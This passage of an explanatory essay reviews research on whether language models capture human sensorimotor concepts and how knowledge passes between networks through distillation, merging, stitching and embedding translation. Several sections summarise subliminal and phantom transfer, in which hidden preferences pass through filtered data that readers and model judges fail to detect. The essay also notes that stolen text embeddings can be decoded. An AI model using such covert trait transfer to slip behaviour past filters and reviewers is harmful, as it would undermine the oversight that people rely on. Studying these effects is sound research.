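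The team tried several ways to close the gap. Asking for twelve properties instead of four helped some models a little. Telling models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing made the match worse. Asking what an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 0.34. Two models trained only to predict text scored 0.41 and 0.45, somewhat better than the versions trained further as assistants. Assistant training may therefore be part of why chatbots answer so unlike people, though even the text-only models scored far below the ceiling.

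The researchers consider the gap specific to abstract words, but their second experiment gives some reason to doubt this. For the 119 concrete words it included, the best model reached 0.53, well below the human ceiling of 0.92, though above the 0.37 that the best model reached for abstract words.

To find out whether the missing information was inside the models, the team examined two versions of Gemma 3 with a sparse autoencoder. This second network separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. The researchers wrote prompts that stopped just before a particular noun, such as a sentence about a secret birthday party that should end in "surprise", and recorded which features were active at that point. They then compared the activity of these features with people's ratings of other nouns.

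For most of the rating scales, the best-matching feature correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. One feature became active for food and taste, and another for emotions and motives. Some features tracked people's ratings better than the model's own stated ratings did. However, these were the best matches out of many candidates, and some features also responded to unrelated words.

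The researchers also tested what the features do by holding one at a high level while Gemma listed properties. Turning up the sensory feature raised the share of answers about sensations and movements by 5.3 percentage points, and turning up the social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 points. The features therefore influence the output, but turning them up did not make the model choose the same kinds of properties as people for the same words. The team treats this test as a check on the features, not as a solution.

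### Sensory structure in ordinary text

Other researchers have found a good deal of sensory information in text. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues showed that language models arrange colour words in a way that resembles how people perceive colours. Marmor had found something similar in blind students decades earlier.

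In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the vectors inside Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text, instead of asking it for ratings. They gave it example descriptions paired with words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the vector from which it had to produce "moon". With 24 examples, it produced the right word 89 per cent of the time.

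The vectors also held information that was not requested in the descriptions. The team used them to predict how people rate the members of a category on some quality, such as the speed of various animals. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at above 0.5 on 48 of 52 such scales, and half of the correlations were above 0.8. The vectors also predicted part of the activity in three people's visual cortex as they looked at pictures of the same objects, most successfully in regions involved in recognizing objects.

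The model did worse when the answer depended on how something looked. In one test, people chose the odd one out of three pictured objects. Similarities between the model's vectors predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, and people disagree too much for any prediction to exceed about 68 per cent. The gaps were largest for colour, followed by texture and shape. Ningyu Xu and colleagues compare this with blind people's knowledge of appearance, which is also weakest for colour.

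Much simpler programs recover some of the same information. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected Lancaster-style ratings from 291 Mandarin speakers. They fitted a formula to predict a word's ratings from its vector, and tested it only on words left out of the fitting. They used an older type of vector that is the same in every sentence, partly so that pictures or published ratings in the training data could not explain the results. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings, and the similarity analysis gave 0.54. For "breakfast", people's average ratings were 3.6 for sight and 4.5 for taste, while the formula predicted 3.3 and 3.0.

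The low taste rating for breakfast is typical. The correlation was highest for sight, at 0.78, and lowest for taste, at 0.39. But Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, predicted the English Lancaster ratings for about 34,000 words and phrases and made their smallest errors on taste and smell and their largest on sight and hearing. This is probably because most words have almost nothing to do with taste. In the Chinese data, more than 80 per cent of words scored below 1 for it. A program can therefore keep its errors small by predicting low ratings for nearly every word, even if it is bad at ranking the few words that do relate to taste. How much information about taste text appears to contain thus depends partly on the measure used.

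Gupta and colleagues also invented words such as "crilollering", which their program rated as strongly connected with hearing. They asked 281 students which of these words suggested each sense or body part. The program's ratings correlated with the students' choices for six of the eleven senses and body parts, including hearing, sight and taste. But the invented words don't refer to anything, so these results concern what a word's spelling suggests to people, not knowledge of anything in the world.

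How a language model represents a scene also depends on its instructions. Wang and colleagues gave captions to Qwen3, a text-only model, and asked it to imagine either seeing or hearing each scene and to continue writing. For each caption, they found the ten other captions that the model represented most similarly. They then counted how many of these matched the ten pictures that a network trained only on images represented as most similar to the caption's own picture. This overlap increased when Qwen3 was asked to imagine seeing the scene and decreased when it was asked to imagine hearing it, though imagining hearing increased the overlap with a network trained only on sounds.

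One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a dish of fried rice in an omelette. When the model wasn't told to imagine the caption, it wrote about where the dish came from, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see it, the model described rice, egg and toppings, and the neighbours included pancakes and spaghetti. The overlap fell both when the researchers removed sensory words from the model's text and when they added random visual words to the captions, so the details had to suit the scene.

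This is a fair reply to Qihui Xu and colleagues, who asked only for numerical ratings, because a model may contain more sensory information than it uses in a quick rating. But the effect appeared only when the model wrote a continuation, and some of it probably comes from having a fuller description to work with. The practical benefit was small. When another version of Qwen3 answered questions about pictures using only their captions, telling it to imagine seeing the pictures raised its accuracy from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent.

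Training on ratings has a much larger effect. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o mini further on people's sensorimotor ratings for about 2,400 English words. On words outside the training set, its representational similarity to people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English score, to 0.58. Similarity for bodily action rose from 0.11 to 0.35, even though the Dutch data covered only the senses.

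The improvement for new words suggests that the model already had much of the relevant information and learned how to use it. It might also have learned how people use the scale. When Wu and colleagues trained it on sensory knowledge in a question-and-answer format, its ratings improved far less. People with bodies supplied the ratings, so the result does not show what a model could learn from ordinary text alone. The formulas for Chinese and English words also needed people's ratings.

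### What a matching rating measures

The Lancaster questions are about how much people experience something by seeing, smelling or touching it. Anyone can learn from a book that people experience roses by smelling them. A person with no sense of smell could therefore give roses a 5 for smell, and so could Jackson's Mary if she had never smelled one. The models in the first study were in a similar position. When Qihui Xu's team asked them how strongly they experienced things, the team got replies that the models had no body, so the researchers instead asked what "human beings" experience.

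These ratings therefore mainly test inferential competence. A model that rates "cat" high for sight and touch and low for taste has captured something true about cats and people. It may still be unable to tell a cat from a fox, and a text-only model cannot process a photograph of either. Even perfect ratings would not be evidence that the model has experienced anything. The same is true of matching the visual cortex, because a researcher can use the vectors to predict a person's brain activity without the model seeing what the person saw.

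Low scores are also hard to interpret. Someone who answers "sympathy" with "card, tea, vote" understands the word, though the list contains no feelings. Chlapanis and colleagues found that the same models scored best on ratings and worst on free lists, which suggests that the lists measure response habits as well as knowledge. They leave open whether a model has, or could acquire, anything like the ability to simulate experience, which Barsalou's theory requires.

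Some differences between language models and people have causes other than the lack of a body. *CogGym* (2026) compared models with people across a large collection of psychology experiments. In the text-only experiments, Claude Opus 4.7's answers accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93 per cent for other people's answers. If models are imperfect at predicting human judgements in general, that may explain some of the gap on sensorimotor questions.

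### Training with pictures

If text leaves out what things look like, adding pictures should help. Qihui Xu and colleagues found some support for this by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, whose training included images, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, whose training did not. They first measured how closely people's ratings for each feature were related to their ratings for sight. Ratings for ease of imagining were closely related to those for sight, but ratings for taste were not. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly for the features most related to sight, and the strength of that relation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the improvement. In the comparison of Gemini with PaLM 2, it accounted for 26 per cent.

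But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and the team calls its analysis a pilot. The same paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o mini is also a problem for the theory, because it accepts images, yet before the extra training its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's.

Chlapanis and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3 with similar versions that also process images. The text-only versions matched people better in both the ratings and the free lists. On the sensory scales, the text-only model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.81, while its counterpart with vision scored 0.30. The versions may differ in other parts of their training, so training on images did not necessarily cause the lower scores, but it evidently did not close the gap between models and people.

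Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, made a cleaner comparison by testing Qwen2.5 and Mistral models from before and after training with images. They gave the models computer code for drawing lines that formed rectangles and trapeziums, and asked them to count each kind of shape. This is easy with the finished drawing in view, but a model given only the code has to work out which lines join up and at what angles. Visualising the drawing would help with that.

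The models with vision did well when they saw the drawing. When they had only the code, they did no better than their text-only originals, and their internal states contained no more information about the shapes. Singh and colleagues call this weak multimodality: a model can use a picture when it has one but processes text as if it had never seen any. People with aphantasia also do without mental pictures, yet they solve Shepard and Metzler's rotation problems accurately, whereas these models had no equally good alternative to a picture.

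The researchers then trained a model to produce, from the code alone, the internal states it would have had if shown the drawing. This improved its counting, even for drawings more complicated than those it had trained on, although its training did not include the counts. So a model can learn to use visual knowledge when it reads, at least for simple shapes, but ordinary training on pictures and questions did not teach these models to do so. The benefit of visual training may also depend on the kind of network. In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) found that training with images helped a text network separate words by meaning, but did not help a speech network do so.

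### Recognising and locating things

Multimodal models can take in a picture of a cat, whether or not this changes their concept of a cat. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other multimodal models on 55 sets of visual problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 77.0 for recognition, compared with 98.9 for people. The researchers deliberately chose difficult problems, and an earlier comparison model scored only 61.1, so the result does not show how often GPT-6 Astra would fail to recognise a cat in an ordinary picture. For telling similar things apart, it scored 86.1, compared with 96.5 for people.

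In Marconi's terms, these models have a good deal of referential competence, which a text-only model lacks. They can also use it to reason about space. GPT-6 Astra matched people at working out how things are arranged in flat images, scoring 96.0 to their 95.8, and came fairly close in three dimensions, scoring 89.6 to their 94.1. It completed 78 per cent of a set of navigation tasks. Exact measurement was harder, and even the best model's errors in reconstructing a three-dimensional scene were more than twice those of a specialised program.

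*MarrBench* (2026) found a similar difference when AI agents had to reproduce the structure of images. The agents were better at identifying what an image contained than at drawing it accurately, and did worse with real photographs than with computer-generated pictures. In one task on retinal images, a specialised network scored 97.5 and the best agent 18.8. People who can recognise a cat may also draw it badly, so poor drawing is only weak evidence of poor recognition. The benchmark could not show whether the agents lost the details while looking, remembering or writing the drawing program.

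Other tests are harder visually. On the counting problems in *HumanSightBench* (2026), models averaged 16 per cent even with three attempts, and about 40 per cent at recognising contours. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on the counting problems that Rasheed and colleagues used, which shows how much scores depend on the choice of pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks that require looking back at an image repeatedly, such as counting separate regions. The three people who took it averaged 96 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 11 per cent. That was in July, before GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may be smaller now.

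Understanding a scene also means inferring what the picture does not show, such as whether a sofa will fit through a door or what someone is about to do. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on such problems. About 53 per cent came from misperceiving something visible, such as which way a person was facing, and 41 per cent came from a wrong inference about something hidden or about to happen. Only 5 per cent came from faulty logic after the model had the facts of the scene right.

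## Knowledge passed from one neural network to another

Researchers can read every number inside two neural networks and control everything that passes between them, so they can test how alike a sender and a receiver must be for knowledge to pass from one to the other. When they compare a language model with a person, they can fully examine only the model.

### Can different networks share a concept?

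The activity of a network's units at any moment is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Churchland, who imagined the lecturer on Mary's television, proposed that two concepts are similar if their points lie close together in such a space.

In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that Churchland's account doesn't explain how two different minds can share a concept. Your brain and mine have different numbers of cells, connected in different ways, so a dimension of one need not correspond to any dimension of the other. To say that your point for "cat" is in the same place as mine, we must already know that the dimensions mean the same thing, but sameness of meaning was what Churchland wanted to explain. Fodor and Lepore also argued that if every concept depends on its relations to all the others, a difference anywhere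 would change all of them, and people could never communicate.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, agreed that meaning depends on relations but denied that the dimensions have to match. They measured the distances between points within each network and correlated the two sets of distances, much as researchers later did with language models and people.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 measurements of coloured samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the measurements in one of four numerical codes, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. Networks that used the same code but started from different random weights arranged the colours similarly, with correlations above 0.87. For three of the codes, correlations between networks that used different codes were also above 0.8. In a second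 experiment, the number of units in the middle layer made little difference. Networks with three to ten of these units had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another.

The case for different "species" is weaker than these figures suggest. Two of the codes were almost perfectly correlated before training, and a third was fairly similar to both. Only the fourth, which numbered the samples in order, was very different. In the second experiment, networks that used it had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that used the ordinary measurements. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this mostly to shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which would push them towards similar groupings. Still, the experiments are a good answer to the claim that networks with different units can't be compared.

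Similar distances can also arise for different reasons. Suppose every round fruit in a test is red and every long one is yellow. A network that responds only to shape and a network that responds only to colour could then produce the same distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrongly inferring similar mechanisms from similar representations may explain some contradictory findings about brains and networks. The method also can't detect a difference in experience that leaves the distances unchanged. Laakso and Cottrell accept this, and say only that we can compare representations even if we can't compare experiences.

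### A preference for cats in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, a kind of transfer that seemed to require much more than a similar arrangement of concepts. A researcher tells one language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and asks it to continue sequences such as "192, 437, 362". A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researcher then trains a student, a copy of the original model that is not given the instruction about cats, on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat more often than it did before training.

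The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. When training could change every weight, a student named the cat only 3 per cent of the time. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of additional numbers. With the smallest possible addition, a student named the cat 87 per cent of the time. Students with a hidden preference may also mention their preferred animal when asked for a short story.

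Cloud's team asked other language models to judge the number sequences, and also gave a model the sequences as examples in a prompt, but neither method revealed the preference. The student therefore acquires something from training on the sequences that a reader apparently can't get from them. Training changes the student's preference among animals it already knows. It doesn't teach the student the concept of a cat, because the student already had whatever concept of a cat the original model had.

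### The argument from a shared start

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this when teacher and student begin with the same weights. To illustrate, suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*. Its numerical output is 2*a* + *b*, and its liking for cats is *a* + *b*. Both weights start at 1, so the output is 3 and the liking is 2.

1. The teacher trains to like cats, which raises each weight to 1.1. Its liking rises to 2.2. Its numerical output also rises, from 3 to 3.3, because it uses the same weights.
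2. The student starts with both weights at 1 and learns to match the number 3.3. Its own output is 0.3 too low.
3. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, *a* rises by 0.06 and *b* by 0.03.
4. The student's liking for cats rises from 2 to 2.09, although its training never mentioned cats.

Now suppose a second student produces numbers in the same way, but its liking for cats is *a* − 3*b*. That training step would *reduce* its liking by 0.03. The same numbers have the opposite effect because the weights affect this student's liking for cats differently.

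The general argument works with any number of weights. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how much a slight change in each weight would change each output. The teacher's outputs on the unrelated prompts then change by about JΔ. The student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJΔ (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Quantum Subliminal Learning*). Its overlap with the teacher's change is proportional to |JΔ|², the sum of the squared changes in the outputs, which can't be negative. So if the teacher's outputs on these prompts have changed at all, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. If the teacher took a small step towards liking cats, the student's first step will also tend to make it like cats more.

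This guarantees only the first step, and Zhang and Chen point out that the student takes many steps, each of which depends on where the last one ended. If the teacher has moved a long way from the shared start, the student may match the teacher's outputs by changing its own weights in quite different directions. In their experiments with small networks, students did better as the teacher's weights moved further from the start, up to a point, and then did worse.

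A version of the experiment with handwritten digits shows that one network can pass on a skill as well as a preference this way. Each network has ten outputs for the digits and a few spare outputs with no task. The teacher learns from labelled digits, and then the student learns to copy only the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. The student can then classify digits far better than chance, even though its training included no digits or labels. In Zhang and Chen's version, with six spare outputs, the student usually came close to the teacher's accuracy.

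In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trace this to the layers that the two sets of outputs share. When the student copies the spare outputs, it changes those layers in ways that also help its digit outputs. The researchers calculate that too few spare outputs limit what the student learns, and that random noise works better than ordinary pictures because it tests more of the network. Training never adjusts the connections that belong only to the student's digit outputs, but these connections can use the changed layers because the teacher started with the same connections.

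Even when a student and teacher start from the same network, the student does not always pick up what the teacher has learned. Zhang and Chen also trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes while still classifying digits correctly. A student that started from the same clean network then copied only the teacher's digit answers. In a small, simple network, the student made the clothing mistake about 41 per cent as often as the teacher. In networks of a type designed for images, the student picked up almost none of the confusion, apparently because these networks handled the two tasks separately.

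### Different starting points

Cloud and colleagues found that hidden preferences generally did not pass between different models. Numbers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Preferences did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had started from the same weights. Together with the mathematical argument, these results suggested that subliminal learning requires the two models to share a starting point.

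That claim turned out to be too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo reported experiments with small Pythia and OLMo models in which they could vary one shared property at a time. They had to train some of the models themselves, because a published set that was supposed to have different starting weights did not.

The researchers trained teacher models to prefer a particular animal and trained student models on numbers the teachers wrote. Control students were trained on numbers written by models without the preference. A run counted as successful if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows gains over a matching control, in percentage points.

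| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain among successes | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same start, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different start, same order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: different start and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same start, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
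| OLMo: different start, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: different start and text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of two different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, runs succeeded more often than chance would explain, so none of these shared properties is necessary. But the usual effect was much smaller between different models. For two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, about four runs in five failed, and the median gain among the successful runs was less than one percentage point. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. This damage was slight in OLMo.

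The mathematical argument is consistent with this, because it shows that shared starting weights are enough to push the student in the right direction at first, but not that they are necessary. The OLMo results also cast doubt on whether starting weights are always the most important thing to share, since models with the same training text and different starting weights did slightly better than models with the same starting weights and different training text.

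The effect might pass between different models through how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with a random one, preserving only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. When the student and teacher were based on the same model, these sequences produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Cloud's team had found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect in a larger model, so the importance of number frequency probably varies between models.

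The student also needs enough prior training to learn from the teacher. In other experiments, Tang and colleagues let the student write ordinary text and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Teachers copied from a very early stage of training could pass on a preference for bears to students from later stages. But students from that same early stage picked up almost none of the preference, even from later teachers that held it more strongly. Evidently a teacher that influences one student can have little effect on another, even when both students are stages of a single model.

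### What passes between teacher and student

There are several explanations of what the student learns, and they are not fully consistent. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mostly learns a single vector. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activity, and the average shift is a vector, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the activity directly. When they added the teacher's shift to a model that had received no instruction, the number sequences that model produced could pass on the preference. Training on the sequences gave the student a very similar shift, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the behaviour.

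This explains why some preferences do not transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make one model favour those animals, and its students did not acquire those preferences either. This may also explain why transfer between different models is weak. A direction that helps one model predict a cat lover's numbers may not help another, because the models represent cats differently.

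However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found this kind of shift only in students whose teachers had received a vector, not in those whose teachers had received an instruction. It examined different models and measured the shift differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Hadley and Gultepe mainly wanted to find out whether the connection between cats and numbers has anything to do with meaning. A teacher with a preference for cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and any model that had learned the saying could pick this up. Alternatively, the connection might be an accident of the teacher's weights. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the connection depended on meaning, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the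 change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Meta's Llama.

This is fairly good evidence that accidental connections help, though it does not show that they explain the whole effect. Hadley and Gultepe go further and compare the teacher to a nearly random network, in which similar animals need not produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found, however, that related preferences tended to change the teacher's numbers in similar ways. A teacher told that its favourite colour was emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In about 56 per cent of 900 tests, some related answer gained more than the teacher's own preference did. So the numbers may preserve a rough category, even if their connection with that category makes no sense to a person.

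Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning was entirely a by-product of LoRA. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with a medium-sized addition, weaker with smaller or larger ones, and absent when training could change all the weights. When Feng and colleagues later chose a suitable learning rate for each size, transfer was strongest with the smallest addition and fell steadily as the size increased. Limiting the student's changes in other ways also strengthened transfer, as did training on more sequences. Tang and colleagues produced transfer in Pythia without LoRA, so the effect can't be only a by-product of that method.

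Feng and colleagues hypothesise that limiting a student's freedom favours simple solutions. A student with plenty of freedom can learn the details of the numbers in many ways, but for one with little freedom, acquiring a preference for cats may be one of the easiest ways to predict the numbers. They expect that more complicated preferences may need a different amount of restriction.

Another of Nief and colleagues' findings holds whatever the role of LoRA. One Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using prompts that began with the standard sentence identifying it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. When questions about its favourite animal began with the same sentence, the student named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time. Without that sentence, it did so 12.9 per cent of the time, not far above the 8.9 per cent for an untrained model. A person's preference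 would not normally depend on such a sentence, so it is misleading to compare this result with a person forming a lasting preference.

### Distillation when the content is visible

Subliminal learning is an unusual result of distillation, a common method in which a student network trains on a teacher network's outputs, usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. The student can have a different design from the teacher because many networks can learn from the same outputs.

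In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small neural network, the student, to recognise handwritten digits using the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. For each picture, the teacher gave a probability for every digit, so its output could show that one 2 looked slightly like a 3 and another slightly like a 7. They removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training data. At first the student answered "3" too rarely, but after they adjusted a single number to correct this, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test.

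The student learned what a 3 looks like from how much other digits resemble it. Martha similarly worked out cherry red from the shades on either side, and both relied on things they had already seen. The student could detect curves and lines in the other digits, and the teacher's probabilities indicated which of these would also belong in a 3.

A language model can learn from ordinary sentences written by another model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 reasoning model, and they became much better at mathematics. Their designs and starting weights differed from R1's, but a worked solution to an equation shows its steps, so any model that can already follow those steps can learn from it.

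The student's existing abilities still matter. In another 2025 study, Yuetai Li and colleagues found that models with three billion weights or fewer often learned more from short explanations, or from smaller teacher models, than from the long reasoning of the strongest models. This problem is also familiar in human classrooms, and it can arise even when the teacher and student have different kinds of brain.

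Some cases fall between an open lesson and a hidden preference. Feng and colleagues describe phantom transfer, a method in which a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests. A filter removes answers that mention the country, and a language model removes others that seem to favour it. Student models from other families can still pick up the preference. Later work found that the answers contained subtle traces of it, which people and language models could often identify by reading them. This makes the transfer between families much less mysterious, because readers built differently from the teacher can also find the traces.

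In Tang and colleagues' experiment with next-word probabilities, the transfer also looked less hidden on closer inspection. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The training text didn't mention bears, but the student also had access to the probability the teacher gave the word "bear" at each point. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from these probabilities. Almost nothing then passed between Pythia models of different sizes, but some of the effect remained when teacher and student were the same model.

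### Combining and connecting networks

Networks can share weights as well as outputs, because an engineer can copy or combine the weights. Averaging is the simplest way to combine them, but it easily goes wrong. Suppose two networks each have one unit that detects pointed ears and one that detects whiskers, but the units are in the opposite order. The two networks behave identically, but when their weights are averaged, both units respond half to ears and half to whiskers. The combined network can no longer tell an animal with only pointed ears from one with only whiskers.

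Averaging works much better when both networks are versions of one that was already substantially trained, because their units usually still serve the same functions. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged image models that had been further trained from the same network with different settings. The average was often more accurate than the best single model. The same year, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed that some networks with different starting points can be combined if their units are reordered first. This works only if the networks have learned sufficiently similar units, and it worked best with very wide networks.

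Another method, stitching, does not require the weights to match. An engineer takes the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, and trains a small connecting layer between them. In 2021 Yamini Bansal and colleagues joined image networks that had started from different weights, and even networks trained for different tasks, with little loss of accuracy. The connecting layer was too simple to do much of the recognition, so the later layers must have been able to use the information extracted by the first network's early layers.

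In 2022, Jack Merullo and colleagues connected image networks to a language model that had learned from text alone. They left the networks and the model unchanged and trained only a linear map between them, which turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying and adding. The language model could then describe pictures and answer questions about them.

One of the image networks had also learned without words. It was about as good as the others at conveying visual properties, such as whether an animal was large or small, but worse at conveying the kind of animal, such as a hippo or an elephant. Networks trained with labels or captions conveyed these categories better.

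This suggests that a text-only model's words have something in common with what a camera records. If the two networks had arranged things in unrelated ways, such a simple map should not have worked for pictures outside its training. The map still had to be trained on pairs of pictures and captions to match one arrangement to the other. A text-only model may therefore have learned a good deal about cats that would help it use a picture, but still need someone to connect it to the picture.

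### A common arrangement

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this similarity will increase as models improve. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's image of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so networks that learn to predict either well should end up representing the same things as similar to each other.

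Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia pictures and their captions to compare image networks with language models, counting how many of an item's nearest neighbours the two had in common. Better language models agreed more closely with the image networks, but the highest score was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was mostly noise or reflected important disagreements between the networks. They also acknowledged that some information may not pass between pictures and words, such as what it is like to see a total solar eclipse.

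In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can score as more alike on such measures merely because of their size. When they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text still shared more neighbouring items than chance would predict. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which different networks place many of the same items close to "cat" but may differ in how far they place "cat" from an unrelated concept such as "invoice".

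Laakso and Cottrell had to know which points in the two networks corresponded before they could compare distances. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues did not need this information. They worked with text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages. They took a collection of vectors from each of two models. No passage was represented in both collections, and they did not give the program any information about which vectors had similar meanings.

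The program learned to translate from one set to the other under several constraints. Its translations had to be hard for a second network to distinguish from genuine vectors. A vector translated there and back had to return close to where it began, and vectors that were close together had to stay close after translation. For some pairs of models, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. In the best cases, the program matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors without a mistake.

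The commenter at Overcoming Bias imagined a similar task, in which a network's symbols are renamed and only one interpretation would fit a large enough set of relations. The program found a good interpretation in practice, at least between two models trained on human text. But matching two models is easier than connecting either one with the world. An alien who intercepted both sets of vectors could learn to translate between them without learning that any of the vectors represented cats.

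An intruder could also use the method to extract information from stolen vectors. Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of emails into the vector space of a model they understood, and recovered some information from many of the emails. Companies that store vectors instead of documents therefore can't assume that the vectors are unreadable.

### Did sharing turn out to be easy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2008, as part of their argument over content and architecture. Yudkowsky expected that AI systems would have difficulty trading what they had learned. He thought that even two systems with the same design would form their own concepts when they first saw an apple, and would build further thoughts on those concepts in what amounted to different languages. Hanson thought that designs differed so much only because the field was young. He expected designs to become more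 standard, which would make sharing easier.

People who reread the debate in 2023 disagreed about who had been right. Those who favoured Hanson pointed out that most leading systems now used one design, the transformer, and that engineers routinely reused parts of trained networks. Engineers could attach a language model to an image network or average two related models. Critics replied that companies still trained most new models from scratch, and that averaging usually worked only when the models shared a starting point. One doubted that anyone could easily move a fact that only one language model had learned into another that had learned different facts. Someone else suggested that there was little reason to try, since most large models had been trained on much the same text.

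Hanson was right about the designs, and the success of stitching and translation makes Yudkowsky's comparison with different languages look too pessimistic, or at least suggests that the languages are fairly easy to translate. But the single-fact example from Hanson's critics is reasonable. To give a model a new fact, people still usually write it in a sentence and include that in the prompt or in further training data. This works between very different models, as it does between people, because both sides can already use the sentence.

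### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Lisa Schut and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, tried to pass knowledge from a neural network to people without putting it into sentences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules by playing against itself, and became much stronger than any human player. It was not trained on human games, so some of what it learned might have been new to experts.

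Schut's team searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. They then collected examples of each candidate by finding positions in which its direction was especially active. To find new concepts, they kept the directions that were easier to construct from AlphaZero's games than from games between strong human players.

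A direction in one network might be useless to anyone else, so before involving people, the researchers tested whether another network could learn it. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves from the later version in positions that illustrated the concept. It trained to match the later version's choices in some of these positions and was then tested on others. The researchers counted the concept as teachable if the student improved more than one trained on unrelated positions, a test that many candidates failed.

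This student had the same design as its teacher and much of the same training, so its success did not guarantee that a person would learn the concept. The team next recruited four of the world's leading grandmasters. Each first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. The grandmasters received no description of the concepts in words.

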